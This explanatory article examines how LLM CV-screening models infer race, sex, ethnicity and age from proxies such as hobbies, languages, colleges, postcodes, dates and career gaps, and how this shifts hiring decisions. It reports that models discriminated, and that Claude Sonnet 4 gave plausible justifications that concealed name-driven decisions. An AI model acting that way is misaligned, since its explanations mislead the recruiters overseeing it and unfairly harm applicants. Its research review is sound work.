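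Removing the header could even widen a gap. When GPT-4o-mini acted as a recruiter, it gave slightly lower estimates to CVs with a male header, which offset part of the advantage from the male descriptions. Without the header, men's advantage would grow from 0.62% to 1.03%. The header effect could be chance, but its direction matches Gao and colleagues' results, in which the same model favoured women by 1.85 points when deciding whom to interview.

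These shares depend on how strongly the researchers worded the descriptions. They added an adjective, a leadership phrase and a sentence about colleagues' opinions to every CV, which is probably more gendered language than most real CVs contain. Some of the phrases also indicate seniority. Only men could be a "board committee chair" or "senior manager", while women could be a "people manager" or "team lead", so a higher salary estimate for men may sometimes have been reasonable. Even when both versions used "business leader", men's average was higher in all ten combinations, though in four the difference could be chance.

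### Deleting the name or telling the model to ignore it

Redaction does guarantee one thing, which follows directly from how it works. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two copies of a CV that differ only in the name, and r is the redaction step. If r removes every mention of the name and leaves the same placeholder in both copies, then:

r(x₁) = r(x₂), so P(S = s | r(x₁)) = P(S = s | r(x₂)) for every score s

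Once the name is removed, two CVs that differed only in the name are identical, so the model is equally likely to give either of them any particular score. Repeated runs may still produce different scores, but the name doesn't cause the differences. This holds for any model, including one the vendor has updated. An employer that instead corrected for GPT-3.5-turbo's bias by adding points for Black candidates would have made the bias worse after switching to Llama-3.1-8B, which already favoured them.

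The placeholder that replaces a name can affect a model's choice. When Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B", the models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time, so the label gave men a small advantage. The gap disappeared when he alternated the labels between the sexes. Random codes that don't imply an order would avoid the problem.

Telling a model to be fair does not guarantee fair decisions. An and colleagues got much the same results whether or not the job advert included an equal-opportunity statement. Keita and colleagues compared two roles, a recruiter and a senior expert whose description mentioned fairness training. The senior expert produced a smaller salary gap than the recruiter in seven of fifteen comparisons, a larger one in two and no clear difference in six. The roles also differed in experience, so the smaller gaps may have had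 another cause.

Telling the model which details to use can also backfire. When Keita and colleagues asked the model for a salary "based on the name only" but still supplied the whole CV, the gap between men and women was larger in eight of the ten combinations than when they asked it to use everything. They also cite research in which simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the job. An employer that relies on an instruction has to retest it whenever the model, the prompt or the type of job changes.

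## Can a model infer ethnicity and gender from the remaining free text, and does it act on them?

One club or hobby left on a redacted CV rarely gives away the candidate's sex or ethnicity, but several such details together often do.

### How weak clues add up

The strength of a clue is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the detail is on one group's CVs than on other people's. If 6% of the women who apply for a job mention a choir and 3% of the men do, the choir has a ratio of 2 in favour of the candidate being a woman. When clues are independent of each other, their ratios multiply:

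Odds after reading = odds before reading × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

If half of the applicants are women, the odds that an applicant is a woman start at 1 to 1. Her CV mentions a choir (ratio 2), volunteering at a playgroup (3) and a netball team (4). The odds are now 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 to 1, so a guess of "woman" is right 96% of the time. With only the netball team, the strongest of these clues, the guess would be right 80% of the time. Partial redaction achieves little for the same reason. If the software deletes only the netball team, the odds are still 6 to 1, and the guess is right 86% of the time.

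The probability also depends on the make-up of the applicant pool. If only one applicant in ten is a woman, the same clues give odds of 24 to 9, or a 73% chance, that the applicant is a woman. Multiplying the clues together also overstates the evidence when they overlap. Someone who played netball at school is more likely to coach it later, so the coaching adds little information.

In tests by Keita and colleagues, models given only a title and a name identified Black candidates in fewer than half of their answers. Given the full CV, which also listed affiliations, they identified Black, Arab, Asian and Hispanic candidates in at least 98.5% of answers. The rate was only 48% for Native American and 8% for White candidates, mostly because the models answered that ethnicity couldn't be determined. The White candidates' CVs listed a university alumni network and local mentoring, which could be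 on anyone's CV. Clues that survive redaction may therefore expose minority candidates much more often than majority ones.

### Four extra lines on a Singapore CV

Those CVs still had names on them, but Tan and colleagues tested what models could infer without names. They collected 100 real job adverts from Singapore, covering 20 occupations, and left out any that asked for a particular language or ethnicity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote one CV for each job. The researchers told it to make the candidates slightly underqualified, with too little experience and a missing secondary skill, so that scores could go up as well as down.

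They added a section to the end of each CV with four lines covering languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Its contents pointed to one of eight groups, each combining an ethnicity (Chinese, Malay, Indian or White) with a gender (male or female). Each group had five versions, and one more copy had no added section, making 41 CVs per job and 4,100 in all. Education and work history were identical in every copy for the same job. The table gives one version for each of four groups.

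| Group | Languages | Activity | Volunteering | Hobbies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese man | English, Mandarin | Robotics club (hardware lead) | Repairing electronics | Building PCs, mechanical keyboards |
| Malay woman | English, Malay | Malay dance | Teaching dance to primary school children | Performing at weddings |
| Indian man | English, Tamil | Cricket team | Coaching underprivileged youths | Cricket, console gaming, gym |
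| White woman | English, German, Dutch | Green club (president) | Leading environmental fundraising | Vegan baking, urban gardening |

The researchers then asked models to name each candidate's sex and ethnicity, and scored their answers with macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision and recall for one group. If a model labels 40 CVs as Malay, 30 of them correctly, and there are 50 Malay CVs, its precision is 75% (30 of 40), its recall is 60% (30 of 50) and its F1 score is 0.67. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the groups' scores, so a model can't do well just by recognising the largest group.

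Macro-F1 ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. The instructions described the model as a specialist in Singaporean demography and asked for a best guess based on stereotypes, so these scores measure what a model can infer when asked. A model that is only assessing CVs may infer less from the same clues. The task was also easy for people, because the researchers had deliberately chosen stereotypical details. Thirty-two working professionals in Singapore scored 0.96 for gender and 1.00 for ethnicity.

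To find out which lines mattered, Tan and colleagues removed those on hobbies, volunteering, activities and languages, in that order. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Lines left on the CV | Ethnicity (macro-F1) | Gender (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
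| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

The model could infer ethnicity from the language line alone. That line did not help it infer gender, which it worked out from the other three lines together. Activities helped most, and each additional line made the guess more accurate.

The order of removal limits what the table shows about ethnicity. The language line stayed until the end, and when one clue is enough to reveal ethnicity, removing the others can't lower the score. The test therefore couldn't show whether volunteering at a mosque or playing in an Indian orchestra would reveal a candidate's ethnicity without the language line, so it doesn't show employers that deleting that line is enough.

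### The same question without a language clue

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested that conclusion by giving every CV the same language line, English at professional proficiency. They wrote 20 CVs for four professional occupations in Sydney and added a final section about community involvement, activities and interests. The section pointed to one of five backgrounds (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese) through explicit, community-based or subtle cues. They wrote two texts for each combination of background and cue type, plus one version that pointed to no group, which made 31 versions of each CV and 620 in all.

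Nine open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters received each CV without a job description and had to name the candidate's background or answer that they couldn't determine it. Overall, they named the right background 75.7% of the time. Every model was right every time when the cues were explicit, but accuracy with subtle cues ranged from 8.6% for the weakest model to 69.0% for the strongest.

The overall figure depends on the mix of cues the researchers chose. A third of the marked CVs had explicit cues, and a real applicant pool may contain far fewer. The weakest model's 8.6% is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five groups. Chen and Xiao report that even with subtle cues the models tended to name a group rather than abstain, so some of them must often have named the wrong one. A wrong guess could matter as much as a correct one, since an evaluator can mark a candidate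 down for a background she doesn't have.

The two results are compatible because a language line is enough to reveal ethnicity, but a model doesn't need one if the rest of the text is distinctive. Software can redact a language field by rule, while descriptions of community involvement are spread over whole sentences. To remove them reliably, the employer would have to cut the section, including whatever it says about the candidate's skills.

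### What real CVs give away

In both experiments the researchers planted the clues, and real candidates may mention fewer, or none. *Invisible Signals* (Buyreu Real, 2025), a master's thesis from Universitat Pompeu Fabra, used 921 real CVs that people living in Europe had donated to the FINDHR research project. The donors had also stated their sex, religion and sexual orientation, and whether they considered themselves foreign in the country where they lived.

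Buyreu Real sorted the words in the CVs into types, such as places, occupations and skills, then trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict each attribute from different selections of words. The table shows macro-F1 for gender and for whether the donor felt foreign.

| Words the model received | Gender | Felt foreign |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Occupation words only | 0.73 | 0.45 |
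| Place names only | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| All except occupation words | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| All except place names | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| None (control) | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The model inferred gender mainly from words about work. "Administrative", "assistant" and "waitress" were more typical of women's CVs, and "manager", "business" and "engineering" of men's. Employers cannot redact these words because they describe the candidate's work history. The model scored 0.60 using skill words alone, so some information about gender would remain even without the words about work. It inferred foreignness mostly from place names, many of them Latin American.

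These scores are well below the 0.91 or more that Tan and colleagues measured for gender, and they are probably too high, because Buyreu Real ran each experiment at least ten times with different settings and reported only the best run. In the control, the CVs were supposedly blank, and identical blank texts should all get the same prediction. The model sorted them into both groups, so some text must have survived the removal. The result for foreignness is weak evidence because it is only 0.07 better than this control, while the result for gender is firmer.

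Religion and sexual orientation could not be reliably inferred from any selection of words. This doesn't prove that CVs contain no sign of them, because Buyreu Real labelled only 122 donors LGBT, and the religious group combined Christians, Muslims, Jews, Hindus and others, whose CVs may have little in common. A single line can still be decisive, as with the temple food bank on An Pham's CV.

*Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) gives a higher estimate for gender from a much larger dataset of 709,000 real applications to eight American IT firms. Men and women often apply with different backgrounds, so Parasurama and Sedoc built a sample of 348,000 CVs that paired each man with a woman who had the same degree and field, similar experience and similar skills. They measured how well a model could recover gender using AUROC, the probability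 that the model rates a randomly chosen woman's CV as more likely to be a woman's than a randomly chosen man's, where guessing scores 0.5.

A simple word-counting model scored 0.85 on the matched CVs. It scored 0.78 after software removed names, email addresses and web links, and 0.75 after it also removed gendered words such as "salesman" and "waitress". Removing hobbies, using a list from Wikipedia, left the score at 0.75. A stronger language model, BigBird, scored 0.82 on the same stripped text. Testing redaction with a weaker model can therefore overstate how well it works, and DistilBERT's results may understate what a current LLM could infer.

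The hobbies result differs from that of the Singapore experiment, where hobbies raised the gender score from 0.861 to 0.980. This may be because fewer real candidates list hobbies, or because a word list misses many of them. Memberships did survive as proxies for gender. The words BigBird most associated with men included "eagle" and "scout", presumably from the Eagle Scout award, and Greek letters from the names of student fraternities. The words it most associated with women included "ballet", "actress" and "wellesley", the name of a women's college.

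*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* also reports that race and gender remained predictable from real teaching applications after redaction. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, the choice between neutral words was enough to reveal the applicant's gender in many German CVs.

### Which candidates did the models prefer?

A model can recognise a group without treating its members differently. In Keita and colleagues' experiment, models recognised most minority groups almost perfectly, but racial differences in their salary estimates were less consistent across models than gender differences.

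Tan and colleagues tested whether 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, treat groups differently. In a head-to-head test, the model compared a CV containing the extra section with a copy without it, and could choose either or declare a tie. They ran each pair in both orders and scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The average score is the win rate, which should be 0.5 for every group because the qualifications are the same.

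Averaged over all jobs and models, the win rate was about 63% for Chinese candidates, 60% for White, 59% for Malay and 58% for Indian candidates. Chinese men ranked highest most often. The models' rankings agreed fairly well, with a Kendall's W of 0.73 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

In a scoring test, each model scored each CV on its own, from 1 to 100. A group's top-score rate is the share of jobs in which its CVs got the highest score among the job's 41 CVs, counting ties. If the extra section made no difference, all 41 would tie and every group's rate would be 100%. The actual average was about 30%, and the gap between the best and worst group averaged 6 percentage points. Chinese men again ranked highest on average and Malay women lowest. The models agreed less than in the head-to-head test (W = 0.48).

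Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups in the scoring test, whereas most recent models favour women when only the name differs. The content of the lines may explain this, since many of the men's versions mentioned technical or competitive pursuits, such as robotics, electronics and team sports, while many of the women's mentioned baking, dance and care work. Models' treatment of men also depended on the job. Chinese men ranked first in 15 of the 18 models for jobs with a gender-balanced workforce, but in only 4 for jobs done mostly by women.

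### Ethnicity or leadership?

The same problem affects the ethnic ranking. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a robotics club may suggest useful skills, but their lists of activities differ more plainly in leadership roles. Seven of the ten Chinese versions give the candidate a position such as captain, club president or section leader, compared with three of the ten White versions, one of the ten Indian versions and none of the ten Malay versions. This is close to the order of the win rates. A model that scored leadership roles highly without using ethnicity could have produced much of the ranking.

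The researchers mainly answer such objections by pointing out that the ethnic groups ranked in the same order in male-dominated, female-dominated and balanced occupations. This is evidence against a preference for technical hobbies, but it doesn't rule out a preference for leadership, which is an asset in most jobs.

Their language-only test is better evidence because the extra section listed only languages, so no version had a leadership role. Four of the smaller models compared these CVs with the copy that had no extra section, and all four chose the Chinese version most often. The gap between the best and worst language was 13.3 percentage points for GPT-5-mini but only 0.8 for Mistral Small, so language alone substantially affected at least one model's choices. It is less clear whether this is ethnic bias. About three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so a model might treat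 Mandarin as a useful skill even when the advert doesn't mention it. Either way, the preference would put most Malay and Indian applicants at a disadvantage.

### Asking for reasons

Employers sometimes ask a model to explain its decision, hoping to make it more careful. Tan and colleagues repeated both tests with an instruction to write two or three sentences of reasoning before the verdict. The average gap between the best and worst groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the head-to-head test and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring test.

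These increases are too small and uneven to show that explanations make bias worse, although the researchers suggest they may. In the head-to-head test, the gap grew in nine models and shrank in the other nine. In the scoring test, it grew in ten and shrank in eight. The safer conclusion is that asking for reasons didn't help on average. An employer would have to test the effect on its own model.

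### A missing section and a forced choice

Chen and Xiao ran similar tests on their Australian CVs and concluded that much of the apparent bias in such experiments comes from how researchers set them up. Their results on three design features affect how much to trust the Singapore findings.

One problem is that the comparison CV lacks the extra section. All four ethnic win rates in Singapore were above 50%, which can't be a preference for every group at once. Models may just prefer a fuller CV. Chen and Xiao could check this because one of their CV versions had an extra section that pointed to no group. When models chose between a CV with an extra section and one without, they picked the CV with the neutral section 64.8% of the time and those with sections that pointed to a background 58.8% to 63.4% of the time.

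A win rate's distance from 50% is therefore weak evidence of ethnic bias. The spread between backgrounds is more informative, and it was similar in the two studies, at 4.6 points in the Australian test and about 5 in Singapore. The neutral section's lead is less certain because it is based on only 20 CVs.

Results also depend on whether the model may declare a tie. When it could, seven of the nine models did so in at least 94% of comparisons. When Chen and Xiao banned ties, models overwhelmingly chose whichever CV came first. In comparisons with an Anglo candidate, the ban also produced an impact ratio of 0.39, equivalent to winning about 28 comparisons for every 72 lost and far below the four-fifths benchmark. This disparity disappeared when ties were allowed.

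Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, which is fair in that the models rated nearly all of these candidates equal. But if each pair runs in both orders, a preference for the first position can't produce such a ratio by itself, because a model that always chose the first CV would choose each candidate half the time, for a ratio of 1. Some of the gap may therefore come from a slight preference that only appears when the model has to choose, as Rozado found with men's and women's names.

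A strong preference for the first position can also hide the size of a bias. Suppose a model picks the first CV in 80% of pairs regardless of the candidates, and always picks the Anglo candidate in the other 20%. If each pair is shown in both orders, the Anglo candidate wins 60% of the time, a modest lead even though the model always prefers that candidate when position doesn't decide the choice.

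Tan and colleagues told their models to declare a tie if the candidates were equally suitable, and the models still chose between candidates often enough to produce a ranking. A ban on ties therefore can't explain the Singapore results. That criticism applies more to studies that force a choice.

### How the top-score rate magnifies small differences

The remaining feature is how researchers turn scores into outcomes. Suppose a model scores candidates for 100 jobs. In 94 of them, it gives all candidates for the job the same score, and in the other six it gives Malay candidates 77 and everyone else 78. The average difference is 0.06 points on a 100-point scale. The top-score rate is 94% for Malay candidates and 100% for everyone else, a gap of 6 percentage points, which is about the average gap in Singapore.

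The top-score rate depends on the number of jobs in which a group falls behind, not on how far behind it falls. A group one point below the highest score counts the same as a group 30 points below it. That suits an employer who interviews only the highest scorers, but it would greatly overstate the disadvantage if the employer interviewed everyone scoring above 70.

The large departure from 100% in Tan and colleagues' results also depends less on ethnicity than on how finely a model spreads its scores. When they checked their scoring instructions, the average top-score rate was 62.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 6.5% for GPT-5-mini, even though the gap between groups was wider for Flash-Lite. The original prompt told models to use the full range of scores. In the four models they rechecked, the gaps between groups barely changed when they removed that sentence or replaced it with an instruction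 to give identical candidates identical scores.

The raw scores were much closer. When the models gave no reasons, about five in six group averages were within 1% of the model's overall average, and none was more than 2.3% away. For models that averaged between 65 and 69, 1% is about two thirds of a point.

Chen and Xiao found even less difference between minority and Anglo candidates, putting any effect common to the nine models below 0.13 points out of 100. If scores clustered around a cut-off as in An and colleagues' test, where 0.38 points made a difference of 1.7 percentage points, 0.13 points would make a difference of about 0.6 percentage points. They could conclude little from the top-score rate, because its margins of error were wide and the groups' ranking changed from model to model. With only 20 base CVs, a one-point change in one CV's score can move a group's rate by 5 percentage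 points.

The limit of 0.13 points applies to the average across nine models, so one model could still show a larger effect, or effects in opposite directions could cancel out. An employer uses one model, or a few, so it can't rely on that average.

### Why the answers differ

The main differences between the experiments are in the table.

| | Tan and colleagues | Chen and Xiao |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Slightly underqualified | Meet every essential requirement |
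| Differences between versions | Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | Community involvement, activities, interests |
| Strength of the clues | Stereotypical | Explicit to subtle |
| Sex | Tested | Not tested |
| Models | 18, commercial and open | 9, all open |
| Ties in head-to-head tests | Allowed | Banned or allowed |
| Typical result | Small gaps, similar order across models | No detectable effect on scores |

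The strength of the candidates may matter most. Chen and Xiao's candidates met every essential requirement and most of the desirable ones. When the researchers asked for a yes-or-no decision, most models shortlisted everyone, so those decisions could not show a difference between groups. Buyreu Real cites research which found that human recruiters are most likely to discriminate when a candidate is neither clearly strong nor clearly weak. If models behave similarly, the Singapore CVs, with their deliberate gaps, were more likely to expose discrimination.

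The Australian results don't cover commercial models, which many employers use, and the newest model in the Singapore test dates from late 2025. In Singapore, neither a model's size nor its developer predicted how large its gaps would be, so results for one model don't reliably predict results for another.

The Singapore test shows that a section of job-irrelevant text can shift many models' preferences in a similar direction, but it can't fully separate the effect of ethnicity from that of leadership and other content. The Australian test isolates the unstructured text and measures how easily a model can infer a background from it, but its outcome measures were too coarse to show whether models act on a subtle clue. Neither experiment estimates how much discrimination real applicants face.

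The more relevant result depends on how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 40 applicants tie on the highest score and there are ten interview places. If the software fills the places by lot, each tied applicant has the same chance of an interview. If it has the model pick a winner from each pair of tied applicants, as in the test without ties, a preference too slight to change anyone's score can decide who gets an interview.

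## What do school names, places, dates and career gaps still reveal?

Clubs and hobbies are fairly easy to cut from a CV because few jobs depend on them. Employers use schools, places and dates to check degrees, judge commutes and add up years of experience, so redaction tools often leave them in. A model may infer a candidate's race or age from these fields and treat her differently. Software may also mark candidates down directly for what the fields show, as a filter for career gaps does, and so reject more people from one group without inferring who belongs to it.

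### A college in place of a name

The clearest test of how a college name affects a model's decisions is in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks began by adding names and pronouns that signalled race and sex to just over 100 real CVs from IT workers and asking models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. With little else in the prompt, the average racial gap was 2 percentage points or less in all seven models.

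Karvonen and Marks then made the prompts more realistic by adding a real company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates 6 to 9 points more often than White candidates with identical CVs. Mistral Small, an open model, had the widest average gap, at almost 12 points. The models also favoured women over men, usually by a smaller margin. The researchers suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was causing the racial gap, but the gap stayed about the same when they deleted that language.

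Selectivity probably explains part of the change. Mistral Small accepted about 87% of CVs with the bare prompt and 40% with Meta's details. When nearly everyone passes, few CVs are close enough to the cutoff for a slight preference to change the decision. Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning shrank the racial gap to between 0 and 4 points, but the gap grew to between 5 and 8 when the prompt also said that only about the top 10% of applicants should get an interview. Under one of the warnings, GPT-4o then accepted 6% of White candidates and 13% of Black ones, a gap of only 6 points but an impact ratio of 0.5.

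For the college test, Karvonen and Marks removed the candidates' names and added one line saying the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni tech network. Two of the four colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs), which educated Black Americans when most other colleges excluded them. The other two, Georgetown and Emory, have mostly White students. Howard and Georgetown are in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory are in Atlanta, so location could not explain much of the difference between the two groups.

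The table shows the gaps in favour of Black candidates, averaged over the four warnings. The impact ratio compares CVs that mentioned Georgetown or Emory with those that mentioned Howard or Morehouse.

| Model | Names, bare prompt | Names, Meta's details | College line, Meta's details | Impact ratio, college line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 points | 11.6 points | 7.6 points | 0.88 |
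| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 points | 10.3 points | 7.6 points | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 points | 3.8 points | 2.6 points | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 points | 2.1 points | 2.3 points | 0.97 |

In every model, one line about a college produced roughly two thirds or more of the gap that a full name and pronouns produced. An employer that deleted the names from these CVs but left the colleges would have kept most of the bias. With one of the warnings, Mistral Small accepted 54% of the Georgetown and Emory CVs and 67% of the Howard and Morehouse CVs, a ratio of 0.80, right at the four-fifths benchmark.

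Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that colleges differ in more than race, so the models might have been responding to something else. Prestige is an unlikely explanation, because most league tables rank Georgetown and Emory higher, and a model that rewarded prestige would have favoured candidates from those colleges. The gap also shrank when the researchers edited the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using names alone. This is fairly good evidence that race was involved. However, it comes from four open models, all now old, and from prompts that described the company at length but barely described the job. A model given a proper list of requirements might give less weight to an alumni network.

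A recruiter would not have spotted the bias by reading the models' explanations. In the name tests, Karvonen and Marks searched the stated reasons for references to race or gender and had GPT-4o check them too, and neither search found any. They looked most closely at 63 CVs for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the name and pronouns changed. For one of them, it recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams", citing 20 years of IT experience, an engineering degree and leadership. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, citing an outdated format and a career spent mostly in government and the military. The reasons were plausible in each case, but they applied equally to both candidates.

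Karvonen and Marks report this check only for names. Bias based on a college could be even harder to see, because a model's output could describe the alumni network as a sign of commitment without giving anyone reason to suspect racial bias.

### How far is prestige a fair signal?

The name of a university is some evidence of ability, because selective universities admit students with better school results. It is most useful for a new graduate with little else on her CV. After ten years, her work record is much better evidence and the university adds little. Selective universities also admit more students from wealthy families, so an employer that favours their graduates also favours applicants from those families.

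Under US law, if a hiring practice disadvantages a racial group or one sex, the employer has to show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer might be able to show this for a required civil engineering degree, but would struggle to show that an analyst from Yale will write better SQL than one from Eastern Michigan, especially if a short test would measure that skill directly.

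Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, compared the effects of a candidate's university and name. They used 400 real pairs of CVs and job adverts from 40 occupational groups, half of them good matches. They varied the names and replaced the university with an Ivy League university, an HBCU, a women's college or a lesser-known college. Twelve models then scored each CV's match to the job from 1 to 10.

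Iso and colleagues counted a model as biased by university, sex or race in an occupation if a regression designed to discard weak variables kept that attribute. By this measure, university bias was more common than sex or racial bias. It affected about 20% of occupations in Llama 3 and 40% in its successor, Llama 3.1, which showed no sign of sex or racial bias from names.

The measure counts how many occupations are affected, but the effects were mostly tiny. For Llama 3.1, the average effect of attending an HBCU or a women's college instead of an Ivy League university never exceeded 0.04 points on the ten-point scale. For GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, the averages were within 0.01 of zero. The largest effects, such as the 0.46 points that the first Llama added for HBCU graduates in one group of occupations, came from models that could barely distinguish good matches from bad ones.

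These averages may hide larger effects in individual jobs, and the regression also shrinks the effects it keeps. Iso and colleagues give no such figures for the lesser-known colleges, where a preference for prestige would be easiest to see.

Two features of the design weaken the comparison with names. The prompt told the models to consider educational background, so a model that responded to the university was partly following instructions. The lists of names also contain errors, with Lucía and Juana among the "male" names and David and Benjamin among the "female" ones. These errors would reduce any measured difference between the sexes and make universities look more important by comparison.

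Iso and colleagues found near-zero effects for HBCUs in the better models, while Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 8 points. These results don't contradict each other because, as with names, a preference too slight to change a whole-number score can still change a yes-or-no answer about a borderline candidate.

If an employer decides that the institution doesn't matter, the parser can omit its name and pass on the subject, the level of the degree and whether the awarding body is accredited. Graduates of selective universities then lose some credit, including immigrants with degrees from prestigious universities, whom Åslund and Nordström Skans expected anonymity to disadvantage in Gothenburg.

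### Places

For most jobs, a home address only helps an employer judge the commute. But where neighbourhoods are segregated, a postcode is also a strong clue to ethnicity and income. A full British postcode covers about 15 addresses on average, while an American zip code usually covers thousands of people, so the British one comes much closer to identifying a household.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to an employer in the west of a city, and 200 of them belong to an ethnic minority. Of these, 120 live in the city's eastern postcodes, along with 80 of the other 800 applicants. If a CV doesn't show the postcode, the chance that the applicant belongs to the minority is 20%. If it shows an eastern postcode, the chance is 120 out of 200, or 60%. If it shows any other postcode, the chance is 80 out of 800, or 10%.

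Suppose the software rejects everyone who lives more than ten miles away, which happens to mean everyone in the east. It passes 80 of the 200 minority applicants (40%) and 720 of the other 800 (90%), an impact ratio of 0.44. The software does this without inferring anyone's ethnicity, and removing names would not change the result. The employer could instead ask candidates whether they can reach the site by the start of the shift, which is what it needs to know.

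Deleting the address doesn't remove every place from a CV. An Pham, the invented data analyst, worked for Airedale Water, so her employer's name still links her to Yorkshire even if the software deletes "Leeds". Other places reveal more about origin. The place names that hinted at foreignness in Buyreu Real's donated CVs could come from a school or a former employer as easily as from an address.

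In 2024 Illinois amended its Human Rights Act so that, from January 2026, employers may not use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. If an employer requires applicants to live within ten miles so that they arrive on time, that might not count as using zip codes in this way. But the amendment also forbids employers to use AI in hiring if the effect is discriminatory, so building that rule into screening software could still break the law.

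### Graduation years and age

Most people who go straight to university finish their first degree at 21 to 23, so a graduation year gives their age to within a year or two. School-leaving exam dates are even more precise. An Pham took her A-levels in 2011, which makes her about 33. The estimate makes people who studied later in life look younger than they are.

The remaining dates on a CV can still reveal a candidate's age after the graduation year is deleted. Someone whose first job began in 1998 is almost certainly over 40. Replacing dates with lengths of time still reveals a minimum age, since a candidate with 28 years' experience must be at least in her mid-forties. Old software and discontinued qualifications in the skills list also suggest an older candidate.

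Age is also harder to separate from merit than race is, because experience comes with age and employers may legitimately want it. The evaluator usually needs less information than the CV contains. If a job requires five years' experience, the collection stage can pass on only "five or more", which treats a candidate with six years and one with 28 alike. However, this gives no credit for the extra years, which might hurt the older candidate it was meant to protect.

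Instructions to the model can make scores depend on age even when a CV has no date of birth. Anzenberg and colleagues' sample prompt included an instruction to give recent experience more weight. A candidate whose most relevant job ended in 2009 loses marks under that rule, and she is likely to be older than one whose most relevant job ended last year. An employer might find the rule easier to defend for a programmer whose tools change every few years than for a bookkeeper.

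### Career gaps

Software finds a gap by subtracting the end date of one job from the start date of the next. An Pham's CV lists one job that ended in 2018 and another that began in 2021, so a parser would record a break of about three years. The calculation is unreliable when a CV gives only years. If one job ended in 2018 and the next began in 2019, the candidate may have been out of work for a day or nearly two years. A parser that treats every missing month as January would record a twelve-month gap in both cases.

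*Hidden Workers* (2021), a Harvard Business School report by Joseph Fuller and colleagues, found that nearly half of the employers surveyed automatically screened out candidates with a career gap of more than six months. These filters predate LLMs, and an employer can still run one before an LLM assesses the CVs.

People have career gaps because of childcare, illness, study, redundancy, migration or prison, so a gap is a fairly weak clue to any one of these. But a filter that rejects CVs with gaps of more than six months can disadvantage a group whatever the reasons for the gaps. If 30 of 100 women and 12 of 100 men have such a gap, the filter passes 70% of the women and 88% of the men. The impact ratio is 0.795, just below the four-fifths benchmark, before the evaluator has read any CVs.

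Kristal and colleagues tested a way to hide career gaps from human recruiters in a field experiment published in 2023. They sent about 9,000 applications to British employers, and some of the CVs listed the number of years in each job instead of the dates. These CVs got about 15% more callbacks than CVs with a visible gap. They also got about 8% more than dated CVs with no gap, so hiding the gap can't be the whole explanation. The format probably also made the candidates' experience easier to notice.

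Replacing employment dates with durations hides a career gap from software only if the other dates are removed too. Suppose An Pham's hand-off lists five years as a data analyst, three years as a reporting analyst and a degree from 2014. In 2026, that is eight years of work in the twelve years since she graduated, which leaves four unexplained. A busy recruiter is unlikely to do this calculation, but an LLM may, unless the degree year is removed.

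### Proxies in court

Rules that California's civil rights regulator adopted in 2025 define a proxy broadly, as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected one. A graduation year clearly qualifies, and so would attendance at a historically Black college. It is debatable whether a career gap is correlated closely enough with disability or sex to qualify.

The main American test of such proxies is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit about software that many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. His CV lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, according to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and been rejected every time. One rejection came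 less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., which he offers as a sign that no person made the decision.

The line "Morehouse, 1995" on one applicant's CV is a clue to his race, sex and age. Morehouse is a historically Black college for men, and someone who graduated at 22 in 1995 was about 44 in 2017. Fisher Phillips' *AI Workplace Screener Faces Bias Lawsuit*, a law firm's summary, reports that his complaint relied on the college for race and the graduation year for age. The complaint also argued that the personality tests some employers require could reveal his mental health conditions.

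His record of rejections is striking but doesn't prove discrimination. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' 2024 figures of more than 356 million applications through Workday's software and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, 100 rejections in a row would happen about four times in 10,000. But one person's applications are not independent, because the same weakness in a CV can lead to rejection every time. Among so many applicants, some will also have long runs of rejections by chance.

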